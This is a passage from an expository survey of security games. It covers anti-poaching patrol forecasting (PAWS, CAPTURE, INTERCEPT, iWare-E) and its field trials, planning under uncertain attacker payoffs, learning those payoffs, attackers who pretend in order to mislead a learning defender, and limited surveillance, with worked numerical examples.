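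It also chose coverage for each square without checking that any set of routes could deliver it, a mistake already seen in scheduling air marshals. Suppose the four targets of the running example are squares of a park, with the base camp in square 1, and the one daily patrol has time to cover square 1 and one other. The ideal coverage of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 is impossible because every patrol passes through square 1. At best, the rangers can cover squares 2, 3 and 4 about 10%, 33% and 57% of the time. The poacher then goes to square 2, and the defender's loss rises from 0.50 to 1.90.

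Fang and colleagues rebuilt the system around a "street map". They divided each square into pieces of 50 by 50 metres and marked the ones people can cross easily, such as ridges, stream banks and old patrol tracks. They linked each square's entrances and exits, along with camps and mountain tops, by the easiest paths. Animals and poachers also favour these features, so the paths are good places to look for signs of poaching. The software measures distance by effort. On gentle slopes, a rule for hikers adds eight kilometres of flat walking for every kilometre of ascent, so a 3 km path that climbs 250 metres counts as 5 km.

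Even this map allowed about 10^12 routes from a camp. The solver first picks a target coverage, then tries to achieve it with a random mix of routes, generating routes as needed. If it fails, it adds a constraint that rules out that coverage and starts again. In the four-square example, the constraint would be that square 1 gets at least as much coverage as the other three together.

Nobody knew exactly how many animals each square held, so the new version gave each payoff a range, narrower where rangers had patrolled more. It looked for the schedule with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between a schedule's result and the best result the rangers could have had if they had known the true payoffs.

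Patrols in Malaysia then covered 130 km with PAWS and found 0.86 signs of people per kilometre, such as old camps and marks on trees. Earlier patrols had found 0.57, but their purpose was to survey tigers, and Fang and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. Better evidence is that teams mostly followed the new routes and that planners said the routes PAWS gave the highest probability resembled their own.

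### What "nothing found" means

The next models accounted for the snares that rangers miss. Suppose poachers set snares in 40% of the squares in area A and 20% of those in area B, and rangers who walk c kilometres in a square with snares miss them with probability exp(−0.5c). If rangers walk half a kilometre per square in A and 4 km in B, they will find snares in about 9% of the squares in A and 17% of those in B. B then looks about twice as dangerous as A when it is actually half as dangerous. If rangers respond by moving more patrols to B, the next year's records will be even more misleading.

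A record of a find is reliable however short the patrol was, but a record of no find is more reliable the farther the rangers walked. In area A, a square where rangers found nothing after walking half a kilometre still has a 34% chance of containing snares, compared with 8% after 4 km.

Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, put this into a model with two layers and fitted it to 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth. With L(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability,

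chance of an attack on a square = L(a weighted sum of its features, its patrol coverage and whether poachers attacked it last time), and

chance that rangers find the signs of an attack = coverage · L(another weighted sum of its features).

CAPTURE's features include animal density, slope, and distance to rivers, roads and villages. Patrol records show only the attacks that rangers found, so an algorithm alternates between estimating the ones they missed and adjusting the model's weights. Unlike the laboratory models, CAPTURE does not need to know how many poachers there are.

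CAPTURE's weakness is that different combinations of attack and detection probabilities can predict the same finds. A 20% chance of a find could mean an attack is certain and rangers detect one in five, or that an attack has a 25% chance and they detect four in five. Kar, Ford and colleagues report in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* that CAPTURE sometimes gave 80% of the squares an attack probability of almost 100%, which is useless to a patrol planner. The model also took about six hours to run on powerful computers.

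After several attempts to repair CAPTURE, the researchers switched to decision trees, which sort squares by a series of simple tests, such as whether a square is more than a certain distance from a road. Their model, INTERCEPT, takes a majority vote of five predictors built from such trees. Conservation staff could read the rules and judge whether they made sense. On records from 2015, INTERCEPT scored about three times as high as CAPTURE on a measure designed for data with missed attacks. It flagged 41% of the squares with a recorded attack, and 63% of the squares it flagged had one. The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because the researchers had removed contradictory records, about 10% of the data.

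INTERCEPT treated squares with no finds as free of snares. Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues (2018), in *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data*, again allowed for snares that patrols had missed, using a method called iWare-E. It trains 16 models, each with its own patrol-length threshold between 0 and 7.5 km. The training data for each model includes every find but leaves out records of "nothing found" from patrols shorter than its threshold. To forecast what a patrol of 3 km would find, iWare-E combines the models with thresholds up to 3 km.

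The first reported gain was very large. Researchers often score such models by the probability that a random square with a find ranks above a random square without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For Murchison Falls in 2016, iWare-E raised the score from 0.60 to 0.93. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested a modified version on the same park and year in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, and the score rose only from 0.59 to 0.68. One likely reason is that the 2018 model used the distance rangers had walked in each square during the test period, which helps predict where they would find something. Planners can't know this distance in advance, and the 2019 model left it out.

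### Field tests with hidden ratings

INTERCEPT was the first of these models that rangers tried in the field. For a month, they patrolled two areas of about nine square kilometres in Queen Elizabeth that the model rated as dangerous and that earlier patrols had mostly neglected. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares that poachers had not yet set. They recorded illegal activity 25 times, compared with a historical average of 2.3 times a month. But 19 of those records were signs of trespassing, and the trial had no comparison area. A month of concentrated patrols would probably raise the count in any neglected area.

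Later tests had comparison areas, and the researchers did not tell rangers how the model had rated each one. *Taking it for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017) tested an earlier model in Queen Elizabeth that combined decision trees with information about neighbouring squares. Rangers walked about 452 km across five areas rated high and 22 rated low. Xu and colleagues then tested versions of iWare-E in Murchison Falls and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, with three levels of risk. In the table, a find is a sighting of snaring activity in Queen Elizabeth and a square with any sign of poaching in the other parks.

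| Finds per 100 km patrolled | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, November 2016 to March 2017 | 11.6 | no such group | 1.2 |
| Murchison Falls, November to December 2017 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, January to March 2018 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Srepok, December 2018 to January 2019 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Srepok, February to March 2019 | 9.8 | under 3 | 0 |

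The Queen Elizabeth result is less decisive than it looks, because the finds came from only two of the five high-risk areas and three of the 22 low-risk ones. If the ratings had no predictive value, at least two of the five areas with finds would still be rated high-risk about 22% of the time by chance.

In the first Murchison test, the high-risk squares had the fewest finds per kilometre. Xu and colleagues compare the share of squares with a find, which was 33% for high risk, 24% for medium and 20% for low. Neither measure is fair, because the rangers, guided by their own judgement, walked about 4 km in each high-risk square and 1.5 km or less in each of the others. The extra walking made a find more likely, which raises the high-risk squares' share. But a square can count for only one find, so the extra walking also tends to lower their finds per kilometre.

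The first Srepok test avoids this problem, because rangers covered 2.3 to 2.8 km per square in all three risk groups. They found poaching in a third of the high-risk squares, 13% of the medium-risk ones and none of the low-risk ones. This is the best evidence that the forecasts work, though the squares came from only 15 blocks, and neighbouring squares tend to be alike.

Srepok's rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with their usual two or three hundred. This is weaker evidence for PAWS, partly because the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Many of the finds must also have come from outside the rated blocks, since rangers found poaching in 32 squares that month, while only 19 squares in the rated blocks had finds over two months.

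### From a forecast to a patrol

Rangers also need to know how far to walk in each square, which a risk map doesn't show. iWare-E can forecast the chance of a find for any distance walked, which gives a curve for each square, and the planning software looks for the patrols with the highest total. In the example with areas A and B, suppose rangers have 4 km to divide between one square of each. Walking only in A gives 0.35 expected finds. Because each extra kilometre in the same square adds less, the best division is 2.7 km in A and 1.3 km in B, which gives 0.39. The software approximates the curves with short straight lines. It represents patrols as flows through places and times, as TRUSTS did on the Metro, so that every route starts and ends at a patrol post.

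Xu and colleagues added a penalty for forecasts based on little data. They used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each forecast its own measure of uncertainty. A square's value to the planner becomes

g · (1 − β · ν),

where g is the forecast chance of a find, ν is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how cautious the planner is. With β = 1, a 30% chance of a find with an uncertainty of 0.5 counts as 15%.

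They report that this increases snare detection by 30% on average. However, they measured the increase by scoring both sets of plans with the penalised formula, which the cautious plans are designed to maximise. Rangers did not walk the two sets of routes to compare them. The 150% improvement that Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues report for their planner is also an increase in predicted finds.

The planner's objective is also open to question. It gives rangers a point for each attack they detect and none for attacks that never happen, so a patrol that scared off every poacher would score zero. The Metro trial had the same difficulty with fare evaders. The models do use past patrols as an input, which lets them capture some deterrence, and one version plans two rounds at once to account for it.

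The researchers chose to distribute PAWS through SMART, a free park-monitoring program that rangers in more than 800 protected areas already used to log their patrols. Perrault and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that the integration was under way. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) describes how PAWS makes forecasts from SMART records and how a ranger in Cambodia removed a leopard snare on a patrol PAWS had guided. Parks that use SMART do not necessarily use the forecasts, and it is unclear how many do in 2026.

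### Patrols that also gather data

A cautious planner avoids the places it knows least about, so the records for those places stay sparse. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* treats this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one. A common solution is to add a bonus for uncertainty, whereas the cautious planner of Xu and colleagues subtracts a penalty. Rangers then visit some little-known squares early on, and the bonus shrinks as they learn. The paper also aims for patrols that do well in the short term, since poachers would keep killing animals during a year of exploration. Its method adapts to a population of poachers, while the next section covers probing a single attacker who always optimises.

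*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) instead replaces the forecasting model with a diffusion model, the kind best known for generating images. The model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, here possible patterns of poaching, and can represent more complicated patterns than a Gaussian process can. The method then searches for patrols that are robust to uncertainty about the poachers' behaviour, and is proven to get close to an equilibrium with high probability. The proof doesn't cover whether the patterns match what poachers will do, which depends on the same incomplete patrol records.

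### Stopping poachers or moving them

If rangers patrol one valley more often, poachers may give up or move to the next valley. Different versions of PAWS make opposite assumptions about which happens. In the 2014 model, each poacher always chooses some square, so patrols can only move snares between squares. In the 2018 and 2019 planner, each square has its own poacher, who either attacks there or does nothing, so patrols can never push poaching into another square.

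The four-target example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose poachers set 100 snares and follow subjective utility quantal response, with the weights fitted to the online players. The rangers start with the equilibrium schedule, then get extra staff and raise coverage of square 2 from 1/3 to 1/2.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
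| Snares before | 9 | 45 | 18 | 28 | 2.36 |
| Snares after | 15 | 14 | 28 | 43 | 2.73 |

The defender is now worse off despite the extra patrols, because many of the snares have moved to the square with the most valuable animals. Rangers in square 2 would still report a great success. If each square had its own poacher, the same patrols could only have helped.

Real poachers probably fall in between, since a long walk or unfamiliar ground may persuade some to stop. Studies of whether patrols deter poaching have been inconclusive, partly because the records reflect both where poachers went and where rangers looked. The field tests don't settle the question either, because they compared risky places with safer ones. Finding a snare in a risky place shows that the forecast was right, but not whether the poacher set his next snare somewhere else. To measure displacement, rangers would have to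 change patrols in randomly chosen areas and keep their effort constant in the surrounding ones, so that a rise in snares found there could not come from closer searching.

### People who live near the parks

Critics of strict enforcement object that it harms people who live beside parks, some of whom hunt for food or gather plants on land their families used before it was protected. In INTERCEPT's one-month test, 21 of the 25 findings were trespassing, fishing or harvesting plants. Some poachers work for organised crime, but a database record of a snare doesn't show whether the person who set it meant to sell ivory or feed a household.

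The game leaves out the harm that enforcement does to the person punished and to relations with the village, so a harsher penalty always looks like a way to reduce patrols with no downside. In the four-target example, rangers need to cover square 4 two thirds of the time to make an attack there worthless. If the poacher's penalty rose from 5 to 20, one third would be enough. Forecasts can add to the burden on residents. The models use distance to villages as a feature, and if this leads to more patrols near a village, rangers will record more offences there.

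Planners could count these effects against a patrol plan or limit patrols in particular areas, much as a constraint can limit unequal treatment at a checkpoint. They could also involve residents in the patrols. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2025) models joint patrols by rangers and community members, and its researchers plan to work with a forest bureau in Northeast China on allocating them. Joint patrols could bring income to villages and give rangers local knowledge. But residents would have to police their neighbours, who may know exactly who reported them.

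## When the defender does not know what the attacker wants

Unlike park rangers, airport police have no record of attacks from which to estimate the attacker's payoffs. In the four-target example, the defender left target 4 unguarded and estimated that it was worth 10 to the attacker. It was worth 12, and this small error raised the defender's loss from 0.50 to 4.67.

If the defender had known the true value, it could have set coverage to 0.477, 0.326, 0.494 and 0.703. This makes the four targets equally attractive again and reduces the loss to 0.52, as long as the attacker still breaks ties in the defender's favour. The same coverage also works well if the value is 10 after all.

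| Defender's loss | True value is 10 | True value is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule planned for 10 | 0.50 | 4.67 |
| Schedule planned for 12 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The defender loses 0.02 by overestimating the attacker's interest in target 4, and more than 4 by underestimating it. If that is the only uncertain number, the defender can overestimate it to be safe, but this doesn't work with eight uncertain numbers because extra coverage for one target has to come from the others.

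### Planning for a range of payoffs

Analysts may be confident that a target is worth between 9 and 11 to an attacker without knowing the exact value. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) give each of the attacker's payoffs a range like this and look for the schedule with the best worst case for the defender across those ranges. They still assume that the attacker knows his own payoffs and chooses the target that is best for him.

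Suppose the attacker's gain from each unguarded target could be up to one point higher or lower than in the original table, while the penalties are known exactly. Can the defender guarantee a loss of no more than 0.75?

- A loss of 0.75 at target 1 requires coverage of 0.25 there.
- With that coverage, target 1 is worth at least −0.25 to the attacker, even if his gain there is at the bottom of its range.
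- He will therefore never choose another target that is worth less than −0.25 at the top of its range. Keeping targets 2, 3 and 4 below that level takes coverage of 0.46, 0.58 and 0.70.
- The four numbers add up to almost exactly 2, so two dog teams are just enough.

The algorithm repeats this test with each target in the role of target 1 and uses binary search to find the smallest loss it can guarantee. Its running time grows with the square of the number of targets. In Kiekintveld and colleagues' tests, it solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time a mixed-integer program needed for 300.

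The guarantee gets weaker as the ranges get wider.

| What the defender knows about the attacker's payoffs | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.50 |
| Gains to within half a point | 0.62 |
| Gains to within one point | 0.75 |
| Nothing | 2.00 |

In the last row the defender can only use maximin, which keeps a dog team at target 4 permanently. Even rough knowledge of the attacker helps a lot here. Allowing for an error of one point adds only modestly to the defender's loss, which is 0.75 instead of 0.50 if the original estimates were right.

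Using payoff ranges also removes the standard solution's reliance on an attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favor. The method considers every target that might be the attacker's best choice, including ties, and plans for the one that hurts the defender most. Kiekintveld and colleagues point out that BRASS, a relative of the COBRA algorithm from the laboratory experiments, is a special case of their model. Allowing for careless choices, as COBRA does, and allowing for misjudged payoffs therefore lead to much the same calculation.

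The method is sensitive to where the ranges end. If a true value falls just outside its range, the original problem can return, but very wide ranges push the schedule towards maximin.

### Planning for the smallest regret

A worst-case planner can waste guards on a target where they make little difference. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one guard and three targets. The attacker's gain at each target could be anything from 0 to 10, and his penalty anything from 0 to 4.

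| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | −6 | 5 | 3 |
| Defender, if uncovered | −7 | −6 | −5 |
| Coverage under worst-case planning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage under regret planning | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The worst-case plan keeps the guard at target 1 because −7 is the lowest number in the table, although a guard improves it by only one point. If the attacker wants only target 2, the defender gets −6 when it could have had 5 by guarding that target. The difference of 11 is the defender's regret, the measure already used for the patrols in Malaysia. Under the regret plan, the defender gets −1.16 against the same attacker, a regret of about 6.2.

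The regret plan reduces regret but guarantees the defender a lower payoff. An attack on target 1 gives the defender −6.66, whereas the worst-case plan never gives less than −6. An agency that would be blamed for any disaster may prefer the worst-case plan, while one that has to justify how it uses its staff may prefer the regret plan.

A schedule that minimizes regret is also harder to compute, because the solver has to compare each schedule with the best one for every possible attacker. Nguyen and colleagues start with a random sample of possible payoffs and find the schedule with the least regret over that sample. They search for the payoffs that give this schedule the most regret, add them to the sample and repeat until the regret stops rising. The search is approximate, so the final schedule only approximately minimizes regret.

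They also use regret to decide what to ask the analysts next. Narrowing a range takes expert time, and much of the narrowing would not improve the schedule. Intuition about which range to narrow can be misleading, as the four-target example shows. Suppose all four gains are uncertain by one point, and an analyst can settle one at its original value.

| Gain that the analyst settles | Guaranteed loss falls from 0.75 to |
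|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0.61 |
| Target 2 | 0.68 |
| Target 3 | 0.71 |
| Target 4 | 0.74 |

The most useful question is how attractive the attacker finds target 1, the least valuable target. The defender wants to steer the attacker there, and the less certain the defender is that he finds it attractive, the more resources it must use to make the other targets unattractive.

### Probabilities and attitudes to risk

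The airport police gave each type of attacker a probability, and DOBSS found the schedule with the best average result. Averaging over the types uses more information than a range does, but it protects the defender only on average, and only if the probabilities are right. Nguyen and colleagues argue that in counter-terrorism those probabilities can be nearly as hard to estimate as the payoffs.

Payoffs that can take any value in a range amount to infinitely many attacker types, and Kiekintveld and colleagues knew of no exact method for that case. They compared their range-based method with an algorithm that samples thousands of attackers from the distribution. Their method did better when all values in an interval were equally likely and slightly worse when the values followed a bell curve. They used the range width that scored best in each setting, which slightly favors their method. Planning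 for the average payoffs as if they were certain did badly in every test.

The game is also harder to solve when there are several attacker types. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) considers the simplest version, with interchangeable guards that can go anywhere. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, and nobody knows whether there is a fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium, the solution that applies when the attacker cannot observe the schedule. In ordinary two-player games, by contrast, the best commitment is easy to compute and a Nash equilibrium is hard.

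*Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) describes an algorithm for the Nash version and also covers other games with the same structure. The algorithm gradually adds guards and uses network flows to move attackers between targets. It runs fast in experiments, but Conitzer, who first wrote up the problem for a research programme in 2015, still has no proof that it always does. The paper also states that the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that a schedule from one equilibrium is still optimal against the attacks from another. The 2026 version of the problem states this only for generic games, which have no coincidences among their payoffs, and credits the result to a paper by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra.

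Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, deals with a different kind of uncertainty. The two sides know the possible payoffs, but chance decides which ones apply after both have chosen. A poacher, for example, may know how often elephants visit a valley without knowing whether they will come tonight. Each side also has its own attitude to risk, expressed in the main example as an entropic utility. If a choice pays X(k) with probability p(k), its value is

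−(1/θ) · log(the sum of p(k) · exp(−θ · X(k)) over all outcomes k).

A larger θ gives bad outcomes more weight. Suppose the poacher gets 10 from valley A on half the nights and nothing on the others, but always gets 4 from valley B. If he cares only about the average, he prefers A, which is worth 5. With θ = 0.1, A is worth only 3.8 to him, so he prefers B. He does better still by dividing his snares equally between the valleys, which gets him 7 or 2 and is worth 4.2. In the standard game, an attacker never gains by spreading his attacks like this.

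Sinha proves that finding even an approximately optimal schedule is NP-hard in this model. Sinha also ran an experiment with simulated poachers and 1,592 GPS-collar positions of elephants in Lobéké National Park, planning patrols with the first 70% of the records and testing them on the rest. More cautious poachers spread their attacks over more areas, and the best patrols concentrated on the areas that elephants visited most. Taking risk into account helped most when the poachers were very cautious and each patrol could visit only one area. It made almost no difference when patrols could visit several.

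The model requires the defender to estimate the attacker's θ as well as his payoffs, but the collar data contain no information about how cautious real poachers are.

### Learning from where he strikes

A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly can try to learn his payoffs by observing which target he attacks under each schedule it commits to. The target he chooses must have been worth at least as much to him under that schedule as any other.

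Suppose the defender in the four-target example knows everything except how much the attacker values an unguarded target 4, which is between 8 and 16. The defender can use the schedule it would choose if the value were 12. If the attacker strikes target 4, the value is above 12, and if he goes elsewhere, it is at most 12. Repeating this with the midpoint of the remaining range halves the range each time, so ten trials narrow it to less than 0.01.

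The general problem is harder because all the payoffs are unknown. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala showed in 2009 how to learn the best commitment with a number of trials that grows as a fixed power of the number of the leader's pure strategies. A security game can have an enormous number of pure strategies. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018), in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, explain a method they published in 2014, in which the number of trials depends on the number of targets instead.

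The possible coverage vectors form a space divided into regions, one for each target the attacker might choose. The borders are flat, and within a region the defender's payoff changes linearly. If the defender knew the borders, it could solve one linear program per region, as in Conitzer and Sandholm's method. It doesn't know them, but it can test whether a point lies in the region for target 3 by playing that schedule and watching whether the attacker chooses target 3. An existing method, a kind of guided random walk, finds the best point in such a region using only these yes-or-no tests. It needs about n^4.5 tests for n targets, leaving out logarithmic factors.

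The walk must start inside the region, and some regions are so small that random guesses would almost never hit them. Blum and colleagues therefore begin with the targets the attacker has already struck and leave all the others unguarded. If he attacks a new target along the way, the defender has found a starting point in its region. Guarding the targets he never attacks would have been unnecessary. The total number of trials grows as a power of the number of targets, and only with the logarithm of the accuracy and confidence required.

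This result depends on the structure of security games. Peng and colleagues showed in 2019 that in Stackelberg games without that structure, the number of trials can grow exponentially. Bacchiocchi and colleagues found in 2024 that earlier algorithms could also need exponentially many trials because they did not account for the limited number of digits in the probabilities a leader can play. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* extends the search to several follower types at once, with a region for each combination of their responses.

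Even the good bound is large. For 100 targets, n^4.5 is a billion, and each trial requires an attack by someone who has learned the new schedule. A real defender might need far fewer trials, because the bound is an upper limit, but no airport could accept even a hundred attacks.

The defender can also lose more by learning than it gains. In the example with the range from 8 to 16, a defender who plans for 16 loses 0.56 per attack, and knowing the exact value would reduce that loss by at most 0.09. But whenever a trial ends with an attack on target 4, the defender loses at least 3.4 more than if it had planned for 16, and it would need more than 50 later attacks to make up the difference.

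Blum and colleagues make the same point with two targets, one guard and two equally likely attacker types. A single trial would reveal the attacker's type, but if he is the dangerous type, it would also expose a target whose loss would be enormous. Unless the game lasts long enough, the best policy is to skip the trial and assume the attacker is dangerous. A defender that has probabilities for the types can weigh testing the attacker against assuming the worst by using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures.

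Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, object that algorithms of this kind are likely to play very bad schedules while they learn. Their method instead learns a model of a noisy attacker from his responses to only three schedules. A perfect attacker's choices reveal only which target is best for him, while a noisy attacker's also reveal how much more he values one target than another. If an attacker with λ = 1 strikes one target three times as often as another, the first must be worth about 1.1 points more to him. The method needs many attacks under each schedule, so it suits parks better than airports.

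### An attacker who pretends

All these methods assume that the attacker's choices reflect his true payoffs. If he knows the defender is learning, he can choose targets as if he had other payoffs, then profit from the schedule the defender adopts.

In the four-target example, the attacker's best lie is to seem more interested in the targets he won't attack. The table shows what happens if the defender believes him. In every row he attacks target 1, as his false payoffs predict, so his choice is consistent with the lie.

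| Values he pretends to place on unguarded targets 2 and 4 | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | His true payoff | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 (the truth) | 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 40 | 0.36, 0.29, 0.47, 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 10 and 100 | 0.03, 0.65, 0.38, 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

In the last row, the defender has almost stopped sending dogs to target 1. Its loss has nearly doubled, yet the attacker's recorded behavior matches the defender's predictions exactly.

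Lying hurts the attacker while the defender is still learning. To seem obsessed with target 4, he has to attack it even when dogs are there 88% of the time, and he loses 3.2 on average by doing so. He recovers that loss with four attacks under the last schedule in the table. A poaching gang or a smuggling ring could accept the early loss, but somebody who expects to strike once would have no later attacks to make up for it.

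*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker who lies in his own best interest normally leads the defender to a maximin schedule, which the defender could have computed without watching him. The attacker in that study could choose only from a limited set of false identities. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) removed that limit and showed that he can always compute a nearly optimal lie.

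Gan, Guo and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy rather than a single schedule. Before it starts learning, the defender announces which schedule it will use for each attacker type it might detect. It can design this policy so that attackers do not benefit from lying about their type, even though this means not responding fully to what it learns.

The simplest such policy in the example is to keep the original schedule whatever the attacker seems to want. The defender then loses 0.50 to an attacker who is only pretending to be obsessed with target 4, but 4.67 to one who really is. A defender who always treats the obsession as real loses 0.97 in both cases. Ignoring the apparent obsession is better as long as fewer than about 11% of attackers actually have it, and a policy between these two may do better than either. To choose a policy, the defender again needs a probability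 for each type, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Forecasting the attacker instead of solving the game

Some statisticians think that the defender should not look for an equilibrium in the first place. Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, treat the defender as an ordinary decision maker facing an uncertain event, which happens to be another person's choice. The defender estimates the probability π(t | x) that the attacker will strike target t after seeing schedule x, and picks the schedule that maximizes

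the sum of π(t | x) · D(t, x) over all targets t.

To find π, the defender describes its beliefs about the attacker's payoffs as probability distributions, draws thousands of possible attackers from them, and works out which target each one would choose. The share that chooses target t is the forecast probability of an attack on t. If the defender believes that target 4 is worth about 10 to the attacker, with a standard deviation of 1, then half the simulated attackers strike it under the original schedule, and the expected loss is 2.58. The best schedule is the one planned as if target 4 were worth 13.2 to the attacker, which has an expected loss of 0.54.

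This leaves a safety margin of more than three standard deviations. The defender gets this margin without a worst-case rule because errors in one direction cause much larger losses than errors in the other. Its protection depends on the accuracy of the defender's beliefs. If the true standard deviation is 3, the expected loss is 1.06.

The disagreement over how to predict an opponent is older than security games. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that a player should use the available evidence to estimate how likely each of the opponent's actions is, and choose accordingly. John Harsanyi, whose work on games with unknown types underlies the Bayesian models in this field, replied that this ignores the main thing a player knows, that the opponent is also reasoning about the game. Kadane and Larkey saw the assumption that the opponent will play an equilibrium strategy as one possible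 belief, which needs evidence like any other.

Ríos Insua and colleagues object in particular to common knowledge, the assumption that both sides know the game, know that the other knows it, and so on. Their objection is weaker against a Stackelberg game than against a Nash equilibrium, because an attacker who sees the schedule only has to compare targets. In that case, the simulated attackers are the same as the types in a Bayesian Stackelberg game, and the two approaches give the same schedule if they start from the same probabilities.

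Game theorists and risk analysts differ in how they handle an attacker who can't see the schedule. He has to guess what the defender will do, which depends on what the defender expects him to do, and so on without end. Game theorists stop this regress by assuming an equilibrium. Risk analysts stop it after a step or two by assigning a probability directly to what the attacker believes. That probability can be hard to justify, but so can the assumption that a terrorist and a police force have settled on the same equilibrium without ever having met.

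## What the attacker sees, and what the defender can hide or reveal

The dispute between game theorists and risk analysts matters most when the attacker cannot see the schedule. The standard model assumes that he knows every coverage probability exactly but does not know where the guards are on any given day. Real attackers may know less, because surveillance takes time and risks arrest, or more, because anyone who walks through a terminal can see whether dogs are there.

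### If he cannot watch

An attacker who doesn't watch is in effect choosing at the same time as the defender, so the Nash equilibrium applies. The defender often can't tell whether the attacker is watching. In the four-target example the defender doesn't need to know, because the best coverage is the same either way. At the Nash equilibrium, the attacker spreads his attacks across the targets in the proportions 24 : 24 : 8 : 3, and dogs reduce the loss by 1, 1, 3 and 8 points respectively. Multiplying each target's proportion by its reduction gives 24 every time, so the defender gains nothing by moving coverage.

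Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every optimal Stackelberg schedule is also a Nash schedule whenever a team that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them. For example, a team that can cover targets A and B together must also be able to cover A alone.

- **A Nash schedule is one that pushes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible.** This is a standard fact about zero-sum games. To extend it, the proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the opposite of the attacker's and adjusts the attack probabilities to compensate. In the example, 24 : 24 : 8 : 3 becomes 60 : 20 : 15 : 8. The defender ranks its schedules exactly as before.
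- **A Stackelberg schedule also does this.** Suppose one left the attacker's best payoff higher than necessary. The defender could take the schedule that pushes it lowest and thin the coverage of the targets he liked best, until they were again his favourites but still better covered than in the original schedule. The defender would then do better, so the original was not optimal. The condition about subsets is what makes the thinning possible.

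Korzhyk and colleagues also give an example where the condition fails. One team covers either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4.

| Payoff | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flights 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 10 | −2 | 1 |
| Defender, if uncovered | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| Attacker, if covered | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If the attacker watches, the team should spend half its days on each pair of flights. Flights 1 and 2 are then worth 3.5 each to him, he chooses flight 1, and the defender gets 9.5. If he doesn't watch, covering flights 3 and 4 is pointless because he would never attack them, so the team always covers flights 1 and 2. He then chooses flight 2, and the defender gets −2. Keeping the half-and-half schedule when the attacker isn't watching would give the defender −2.5.

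Air marshals don't satisfy the condition, because they must fly whole tours. A marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but this would work only if the attacker believed that an armed officer on board would ignore a hijacking. Even without the condition, Stackelberg schedules that aren't Nash schedules seem to be rare. In random games with tours of two or three flights, they made up fewer than 6% of cases, and the share fell to zero as the number of possible tours grew.

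The result is less reliable when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Suppose he strikes two of three targets and the defender has one dog team. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked, or 10 if the dogs are there. For each of the other targets, the defender loses 3, or nothing if the dogs are there. If the attacker watches, the defender should keep the dogs at target 1 two thirds of the time, which deters him from attacking it and leaves an expected loss of 5. If he isn't watching, dogs at target 1 can't deter him and would reduce the loss by only one point, so the defender leaves it open. The attacker then strikes target 1 and one of the others, and the expected loss is 12.5.

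### After a few days of watching

Most attackers probably fall between these extremes. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, models an attacker who starts with a belief about the schedule, sees where all the guards are on a few days, updates his belief and then attacks. In the simplest version, he starts as if he had already seen each possible allocation of guards once.

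In the four-target example, the two dog teams can guard six different pairs of targets. After one day of watching, this attacker believes that the two targets he saw guarded have coverage of 4/7 and the other two 3/7. Whichever pair he saw, he finds target 4 most attractive and attacks it, so a defender using the equilibrium schedule loses 4.67. COBRA's anchored attacker, described with the laboratory experiments, makes the same mistake. A defender who knew that the attacker would watch for only one day would keep a dog team at target 4 permanently and lose 2.

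More watching does not always help the attacker. In an example from An and colleagues, one guard protects two targets worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker, whose gain is the defender's loss.

| Days he watches | Best coverage of target 1 | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.469 |
| Enough to know the odds | 0.50 | 0.497 |

After watching for one day, the attacker always attacks the target he saw unguarded. After two days, he may have seen each target guarded once, in which case he attacks target 1 because it is worth slightly more. The defender can exploit this by guarding target 1 more often. But if the attacker knows the odds that each target is guarded, he attacks target 2 and the defender's loss rises to 0.60.

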